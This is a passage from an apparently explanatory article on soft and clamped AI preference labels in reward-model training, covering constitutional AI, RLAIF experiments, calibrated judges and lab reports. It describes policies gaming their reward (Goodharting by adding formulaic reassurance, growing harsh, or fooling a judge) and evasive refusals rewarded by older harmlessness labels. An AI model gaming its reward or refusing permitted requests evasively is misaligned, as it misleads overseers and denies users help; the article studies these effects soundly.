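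Weak targets can also do harm. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* found that training a policy directly toward soft targets worked poorly when most labels were only moderately confident. Clamping probabilities to 40–60% makes every label at most moderately confident, so the contrast with Bai and colleagues' result is some evidence that weakening the reward does not help in itself.

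### Less memorization of wrong labels

Clamping may also help by limiting the damage from the labeler's mistakes. If the preference model memorizes a wrong label of 0.99, it scores the worse response 4.6 points higher than the better one. Clamping the label reduces that gap to 0.41 points.

Clamping also reduces how much the model can lower its loss by memorizing labels. Starting from equal scores, fitting a label of 0.99 exactly lowers the loss on that pair by 0.64, while fitting a label of 0.6 lowers it by only 0.02. But clamping also reduces the benefit of learning from correct labels. It adds no information about which labels are wrong, so right and wrong labels both lose four-fifths of their effect at the start of training, and their relative influence stays the same.

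Softening helps more clearly when a developer can find the doubtful labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) measured the strength of each preference in a dataset and concluded that most of the labels in the lowest 10 percent were probably incorrect. Flipping those labels reduced their harm, as did replacing them with soft ones, and flipping also made the reward model converge faster on held-out data. Across 20 groups of held-out comparisons, divided by preference strength, the training methods' results differed mainly on the ambiguous and probably mislabeled groups.

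For ambiguous pairs, though, soft labels did not help the reward model distinguish similar responses. A margin, which requires a larger score gap when the preference is stronger, helped slightly. Unlike both methods, clamping after reasoning softens strong and weak preferences equally. It could still reduce overfitting, particularly if the preference model is trained on the same data several times. A developer could check this by comparing the model's loss on training and held-out pairs, with and without the clamp.

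### Less influence relative to human labels

The third possibility is that clamping changed the balance between the AI and human labels. The 182,831 AI comparisons outnumbered the 135,296 human ones, and Bai and colleagues clamped only the AI labels. Multiplying the number of comparisons in each group by the strength of each label at a gap of zero gives a rough measure of that group's influence at the start of training.

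| AI labels | Strength per AI label | AI share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.50 | 57% |
| Clamped to 20-80 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Clamped to 40-60 | 0.10 | 21% |

The AI share would probably fall further during training, because clamped labels stop widening a gap once it reaches 0.41 points, while the hard human labels keep widening it.

For a risky request, a harsh refusal may score well on harmlessness and poorly on helpfulness. When harmlessness has less influence on the combined score, the preference model rewards the policy less for becoming harsher at the expense of helpfulness. This could explain the less extreme responses, and adjusting β would not have the same effect.

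Clamping may also have put the AI labels on a scale closer to that of the crowdworkers' hard labels. If crowdworkers' choices on typical pairs were about as consistent as their 63 percent agreement with Anthropic's researchers, their labels would average out to a gap of about 0.5 points. The AI labels could produce gaps of up to 4.6 points without the clamp and up to 0.41 with it.

This seems the most likely of the three explanations, because it applies even if the developer normalizes rewards or trains for longer. But the evidence is indirect, and the order of the results doesn't help choose between the explanations, since 40-60 would improve the policy more than 20-80 under all three. A more useful test would leave the AI labels at 0.99 and 0.01 and multiply their loss by 0.2, which would give them the same initial influence as clamped labels without limiting the gaps. If the resulting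 policy was as good, the balance between the two datasets would be enough to explain the benefit.

### Clamping, smoothing and temperature

When labels are nearly binary, clamping has nearly the same effect as label smoothing, which moves a fixed share ε of each label to the other response. The smoothed label is (1 - ε) · p + ε · (1 - p). With ε at 0.4, a label of 0.99 becomes 0.598, and a label of 1 becomes 0.6. A developer who has only the labeler's written verdicts can therefore reproduce constitutional AI's clamped labels by smoothing hard labels this way.

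For a pair that A wins, the smoothed loss can be rewritten as

L = -ln σ(r_A - r_B) + 0.4 · (r_A - r_B)

The first term is the ordinary loss for a hard label, and the second is a penalty that grows with the winner's lead. *GRAM* (2025), which trains a reward model to predict a label token for the better response, similarly describes label smoothing as a Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularization term. It reports that smoothing was critical for training its reward models, although earlier work had found it unhelpful for language models in general. This is further evidence that softer targets can help even when they aren't calibrated to individual pairs.

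A smoothing rate of 0.4 is very high if taken literally, since it implies that two in five verdicts are wrong. It makes more sense as a way to reduce the labels' influence.

The methods differ more when a labeler gives a range of probabilities, as it usually does when it answers without reasoning. The next table shows four treatments of the same labels. The temperature is set to 11.3 so that 0.99 becomes 0.6.

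| Original label | Clamp, 20-80 | Clamp, 40-60 | Smoothing, ε = 0.4 | Temperature, 11.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Clamping labels to the range 0.4 to 0.6 keeps the differences between close pairs but moves every label outside that range to the nearest limit, so 0.7 and 0.999 both become 0.6. Smoothing keeps the order of all the labels but leaves little difference among the most confident ones. Temperature scaling preserves the relative sizes of the reward gaps, so it is the best of these methods for keeping clear cases distinct from close ones, provided the original labels distinguish them.

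Clamping has little effect on some labelers because their probabilities are already close to 0.5. Yang and colleagues show a pair of similarly bad replies that their 7-billion-parameter labeler scored 0.422 and 0.577. They place that margin at the 60th percentile of their labels, so about 60 percent of the labels were even closer to 0.5, and a 40-60 clamp would have left them unchanged.

### Averaging several chains instead

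When the labeler reasons before giving a verdict, its probabilities contain little useful information for temperature scaling to preserve. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 mostly reflects how plainly the labeler named a winner in its reasoning. Averaging over several chains of reasoning can distinguish close pairs from clear ones, because the average reflects how often the labeler reaches each verdict.

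Suppose that 60 percent of possible chains favor B for a close pair, that 98 percent favor B for a clear pair, and that the labeler gives a probability of 0.99 to the option it names. The table shows the label after one chain that favors B and the average label over many chains sampled at temperature 1.

| Treatment of each label | After one chain for B | Average, close pair | Average, clear pair |
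|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Clamp, 40-60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Temperature, 11.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A single clamped label cannot distinguish the two pairs, but a preference model could still learn the difference from many similar pairs. The targets for such pairs average 0.52 and 0.60, which correspond to score gaps of 0.08 and 0.39 points. Clamping reduces the noise in the labels by the same factor as their distance from 0.5, so it doesn't make this difference easier to detect. If the labeler always writes its most probable chain, the close pair gets the same verdict every time, and the difference disappears even from the average.

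Averaging without a clamp gives each pair its own label, 0.60 for the close one and 0.97 for the clear one, but the clear pair still has a target gap of 3.5 points. If clamping helped by reducing the influence of the AI labels, averaging alone would not do so on clear pairs. A developer could average the chains and then apply a modest temperature. A temperature of 2 would change the labels to 0.55 and 0.85.

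The order matters if a developer both averages and clamps the probabilities. If seven of ten chains favor B, clamping each probability before averaging gives 0.54. If all ten favor B, the result is 0.60. Averaging before clamping gives 0.60 in both cases, which discards the information about how many chains agreed.

Sampling several chains of thought takes more compute than sampling one, which may explain why Bai and colleagues chose the clamp. They don't report training on labels averaged over several chains.

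### Later use of the 40-60 range

Developers seem to have made little direct use of the range since 2022, partly because many later methods produce no extreme probabilities to clamp. Anthropic's follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, returns to a pretrained feedback model that answers without reasoning. The paper suggests averaging each label over all the principles as a possible improvement, but leaves this for future work because of the compute required.

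*Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, Hugging Face's open recipe for the method, has a model revise its own answer to fit a principle, then records the revision as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. This always produces hard labels, without asking a model to compare the responses. Lee and colleagues kept the reasoning step but averaged the probabilities from both response orders, which softens a label only when the two verdicts conflict or at least one is uncertain. According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, the labeler now commonly explains its reasoning and selects an answer, so a developer may never look at a probability.

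*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which generates test data for safety evaluations, compared training without a clamp to training with clamps of 20-80, 30-70 and 40-60 percent. An AI judge's average coherence rating on a five-point scale rose from 2.82 without a clamp to 3.24 with the 40-60 clamp. Fang and colleagues clamp the preference model's own prediction, σ(r_A - r_B), inside the loss, whereas Bai and colleagues clamped the label.

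With an ordinary clamp function, the slope of the loss is then zero whenever the prediction is outside the range. A pair starts with the full effect of a hard label, 0.50, but has none once either response leads by more than 0.41 points. If the worse response is that far ahead, the preference model cannot learn from the pair that its prediction is badly wrong. A clamped label would correct such a mistake strongly. If the worse response leads by three points, a label of 0.6 for the better one narrows that lead with a strength of 0.55. The experiment therefore supports limiting a preference model's confidence in some settings, but it does not test the clamped labels used in constitutional AI.

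## What models trained on these labels show

Few researchers have trained a policy on AI preference labels and then asked people to judge it. Bai and colleagues did this for constitutional AI, and Lee and colleagues did it for three tasks. A later study used mathematics problems, where an answer key can replace human judges.

### The constitutional AI policies

To rate their policies, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with the models. Two different models answered each message, and the worker picked the better answer. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots of their models, and converted the choices into Elo scores.

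The policies trained on AI harmlessness labels were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels. The AI labels gave similar results whether or not the labeler reasoned first. The policy trained on labels made after reasoning, with probabilities clamped to 40-60 percent, seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on probabilities read without reasoning.

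The two runs also differed in feedback model and prompt, so neither reasoning nor clamping can take the credit for that difference.

The clamped run produced a less helpful and more harmless policy, which counts somewhat against the idea that clamping helped by reducing the AI labels' influence relative to the human helpfulness labels. Less influence should have the opposite effect. The idea could still be right, because the pretrained model's labels may already have been close to 0.5, and reasoning may have made the clamped labels more accurate.

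The advantage over human labels also has several possible causes. For these tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explains its objections over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier period, when workers simply chose the more harmless reply, which often meant rewarding answers such as "I can't answer that". The policy trained on those labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it grew more evasive. It also started from a plain pretrained model, while the constitutional policies started from a model trained on rewritten, less harmful answers.

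A different measure of harmfulness avoids the change in instructions. Crowdworkers rated, from 0 to 4, how well they had succeeded in getting an assistant to produce something harmful. The researchers trained a model on these ratings and used it to score replies to 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, the policy trained on human labels and both constitutional policies became less harmful during training, while a policy trained only to be helpful became more harmful.

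### Harsh and formulaic replies

The constitutional policies became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions when trained with too much reinforcement learning, or added the same reassurance to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea, said it was normal to wonder, and ended by telling the user they were worthy exactly as they were.

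If the preference model scores a response slightly higher for including a kind sentence, the policy can raise its score on every prompt by adding one, even where it is out of place. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. This can happen even if no single label is wrong or extreme.

The researchers' earlier work also found that preference model scores become less calibrated at high values, and a policy moves toward those values during training. Bai and colleagues say that unclamped labels led to more extreme responses, but they don't say which type of label produced the harsh and formulaic examples, so it is unclear how much of this behavior the clamp prevents.

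### Does agreement with people predict a better policy?

Lee and colleagues trained policies on AI labels and on human labels, starting each time from a small PaLM 2 model. People then ranked the resulting summaries and helpful replies, and rated each reply to a risky request as harmless or harmful. The table compares the preference models' accuracy on held-out human choices with the quality of the final policies. For summaries and helpfulness, quality is the share of comparisons the policy won against the starting model. For harmlessness, it is the share of replies rated harmless, which was 64 percent for the starting model.

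| Task | Preference model, human labels | Preference model, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The preference models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on every task, by up to 8 points, yet the policies trained with them did about as well on two tasks and significantly better on harmlessness. The accuracy test somewhat favors human labels, since the held-out choices come from the same source as the human training labels. Part of the gap may reflect the human labelers' habits rather than better judgment.

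To test the effect of label quality more directly, Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies that differed only in the labeling prompt. One prompt was short and asked for no reasoning, and its labels agreed with people 76.1 percent of the time. The other was detailed and asked for reasoning, and its labels agreed 78.0 percent of the time. People preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels in 59 percent of comparisons, or 55 percent after correcting for summary length.

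A 1.9-point gain in agreement thus seems to have produced a clearly better policy, even though the preference model behind that policy was less accurate. It predicted 74.2 percent of held-out human choices correctly, compared with 77.9 percent for the model trained on the labels with lower agreement.

One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the policy's training also depends on the size of the gap between the scores. Labels given after reasoning tend to be closer to 0 or 1, which would produce larger gaps and move the policy further at the same β. The policy might then improve more even if the labels were no better. Lee and colleagues don't report the gaps, so this is a guess. They also trained only one policy per prompt, and their statistical test covers variation in people's choices but not between training runs.

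The link between agreement and policy quality looks even weaker with a third set of labels, which came from the smallest PaLM 2 model, the same size as the policy.

| Labeler for summaries | Agreement with people | Preference model accuracy | Win rate over starting model | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Large, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% and 71% | 63% and 59% |
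| Small, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The middle row has two win rates because Lee and colleagues report two comparisons with the starting model. The rates differ by 4 points, which gives some idea of the noise. With the same prompt, the small labeler's rate of agreement with people was 15 points lower than the large one's, yet the policy trained on its labels did nearly as well.

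Soft labels may explain why such a poor labeler was good enough. The small model gave contradictory judgments on 56 percent of pairs when the order changed. If its averaged labels on those pairs were right half the time, it must have been right on about 79 percent of the others to reach 62.7 percent overall. That 79 percent is close to the large model's accuracy on all pairs. Rounding would have given every label full weight, but averaging moves the contradictory ones toward 0.5, where they have little effect, so the preference model would have learned mainly from the better labels.

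Lee and colleagues found no benefit from combining human and AI labels. They trained another preference model for summaries on both kinds, and the policy trained with it beat the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. Constitutional AI also combines the two, but its AI labels cover only harmlessness and so add information that its human labels lack.

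### The labeler's score as the reward

Lee and colleagues also tried removing the preference model. In their direct method, the labeler reads a single response during reinforcement learning and rates it from 1 to 10, and the policy trains on that rating. The prompt for summaries describes 1 as awful and 10 as perfect, and ends with "SCORE:". The labeler writes nothing. The developer reads the probability of each number as the next token, normalizes the ten probabilities and takes the average:

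score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + ... + 10 · P(10)

The developer then rescales the score to lie between -1 and 1, which turns 7.4 into 0.42 and 6.6 into 0.24.

The gap of 0.18 points is small, but its effect depends on the weight of the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues multiply the reward by 1 - β and the penalty by β, where β is 0.05, so the reward has 19 times the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, training would multiply the odds of the better summary by about 29.

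A score of 7.4 grades a response and doesn't predict how often it would win, so the usual calibration test doesn't apply. The size of the reward gap depends on how the labeler uses the scale and how the developer rescales the scores.

This experiment used the small labeler to save compute. For summaries, people preferred the direct policy to the starting model in 74 percent of comparisons, and preferred the policy trained through a preference model on the same labeler's comparisons to the starting model in 68 percent. They preferred the direct policy to the other trained policy 60 percent of the time. Correcting for length lowers these figures to 65, 59 and 56 percent. For helpfulness, the labeler was the same model that the policy started from, and the direct policy won 66 percent of comparisons with that model.

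Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. A preference model copies the labeler imperfectly, and it becomes outdated as the policy's responses diverge from the starting model's responses it was trained on. The labeler's position bias may also contribute. If swapping the order of two responses reverses the labeler's judgment on more than half of all pairs, comparisons lose much of its information. Scoring one response at a time avoids this bias. Wang and colleagues' finding that weak judges do better when they score responses separately is consistent with this explanation. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

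The direct method runs the labeler on every response the policy generates during training. With a preference model, a developer can pay to run a large labeler once, then use a much smaller model to provide the reward during training.

### A reward calibrated against known answers

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from the company FuturixAI, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, directly on an AI judge's calibrated probabilities. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each of 5,584 mathematics problems, and the judge, which did not see the answer key, assessed whether each final answer was correct.

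FuturixAI built the judge by training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to output probabilities over named options. It reads the problem and the answer and gives a probability for "correct" and for "incorrect", with no written reasoning. The researchers asked each question in both option orders and averaged the results to get p. They then applied Platt scaling, with two numbers fitted to 1,024 answers whose correctness they knew:

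log-odds of reward = 1.036 · (log-odds of p) - 0.556

This turns 0.9 into 0.85 and 0.5 into 0.36, so the judge had somewhat overestimated how likely answers were to be correct. A shift makes sense here because "correct" and "incorrect" are not interchangeable, unlike two responses in arbitrary order.

The training algorithm uses the corrected probability directly as the reward. It subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward. It does not divide by the rewards' standard deviation, so an answer at 0.9 among answers at 0.3 is reinforced more strongly than an answer at 0.6 among answers at 0.5.

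The researchers ran the same training with other rewards. One came from the token probabilities of the base Qwen model that FuturixAI built its judge on, with the same prompt, order averaging and type of correction. Another was random. The table gives accuracy after 100 training steps on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, and calibration error on the answers the policy wrote during training.

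| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | |
| Base model's token probabilities | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | |

The policy trained with the judge did about as well as the one trained with the answer key. The random reward is an important control because other researchers had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are meaningless. Here it added 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

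The evidence that calibration itself helps is weaker. The judge had about half the calibration error of the token probabilities, but the policy trained on its rewards was only 1.3 points better, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Both rewards had also gone through a calibration fit, and the study included no run with uncorrected probabilities. The study therefore shows that a fairly well-calibrated judge can replace an answer key, but not that the judge worked because of its calibration.

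The difference is small partly because all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57 percent of the groups, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from either reward. In the other groups, the ranking of the answers also mattered. When only one of the eight was correct, the FuturixAI judge ranked it first 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for the token probabilities. A Platt correction with a positive slope never changes a ranking, so that advantage came from a better judge rather than better calibration.

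The calibration held up as the policy changed, even though it was fitted on answers from four other models. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. If the policy had learned to fool the judge, the reward would have risen above the accuracy. The policy's answers grew from an average of 837 tokens to 1,056, but those of the policy trained on the answer key grew to 1,049, so the extra length was probably useful and not a way to fool the judge.

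The judge did worse when the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight. The judge was overconfident on these hard problems. For this training, the researchers also gave partial credit for the solution steps before the first error. After 50 training steps, MATH500 accuracy was 74.1 percent with the judge and 75.3 percent with the answer key.

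The fixed shift in the correction may explain this. It was fit on data in which 36 percent of the answers were correct, so it makes the probabilities too high when only 17 percent are correct and too low when most are. The latter is consistent with the slight underconfidence on the full set of problems. A developer who fits a correction once and then trains on harder cases should also expect probabilities that are too high.

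These results concern correctness in mathematics, not values. Math problems have undisputed answers, so the researchers could measure calibration on all 25,600 answers in a run without human checks. For harmlessness, a person has to check each answer, and people disagree. The FuturixAI judge also lost its advantage on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks of preferred and rejected responses. After calibration with 100 labels each, the judge had Brier scores of 0.160 and 0.214, while a conventional preference model trained on 26 million comparisons had 0.079 and 0.153 (lower is better).

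The judge's calibration differs even between types of correctness questions. With the correction fitted on mathematics, its calibration error on computer code was 0.142, and 100 labeled code answers lowered it only to 0.090. The researchers also trained only one small policy, once per reward, using a much larger judge built by their own company.

### What laboratories disclose about current models

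Bai and colleagues published their labeling prompt, their principles, the number of comparisons and a calibration plot. Those details apply to Anthropic's research models of 2022 and don't establish how the company labels comparisons for Claude today. Recent reports from two Chinese laboratories describe a different kind of judge.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer trains a conventional preference model. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the reward comes from simple rules or test cases. For other tasks, the model being trained also judges responses, using rubrics (written lists of criteria). DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to both the judging and the answering, and says this takes only a small, varied set of human annotations. It uses these rewards to train specialist models for different domains, and the final model then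 learns from the specialists.

Moonshot AI uses a similar approach in Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model compares its own responses in pairs and ranks them using three sets of rubrics: core values for the assistant, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, while the model may weigh the others against its own judgment. Moonshot first used a mix of public and internal preference datasets to teach the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there will carry over to subjective tasks.

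The report says that this process makes the judge continuously "recalibrate" its standards. Here, "recalibrate" means updating the standards as the policy improves, not matching the judge's probabilities to outcomes. The judge outputs a ranking, which records the order of the responses but not how close they were. For safety training, a judge returns a hard label, yes or no, for whether an attempt to provoke an unsafe response succeeded.

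The size of the reward still matters in Kimi K2's training. For each response, the algorithm minimizes

(r - r̄ - τ · ln(π / π_old))²

where r̄ is the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, π and π_old are the new and old policies' probabilities for the response, and τ plays a role like that of β. The expression is zero when the log of the probability ratio equals (r - r̄) / τ, so doubling every difference in reward doubles the target change in log-probability. Equal steps between ranks would therefore treat a near tie like a clear win.

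*Kimi K3* (2026) presents Moonshot's later model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge used for Kimi K3 is an AI agent that writes a rubric for the task and then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of two-way comparisons. Such a tournament needs only a winner from each comparison.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* finds that none of these three reports says whether the judge's scores are calibrated, though the Kimi K2 report lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. It also reviews earlier research that used a judge's probabilities as rewards, including Lee and colleagues' direct method, and finds no case where researchers measured calibration on the policy's own responses during training. Judges that only rank responses may produce no probability to calibrate, but a laboratory could still publish how often the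 rankings match people's choices and whether they match less often on close pairs.
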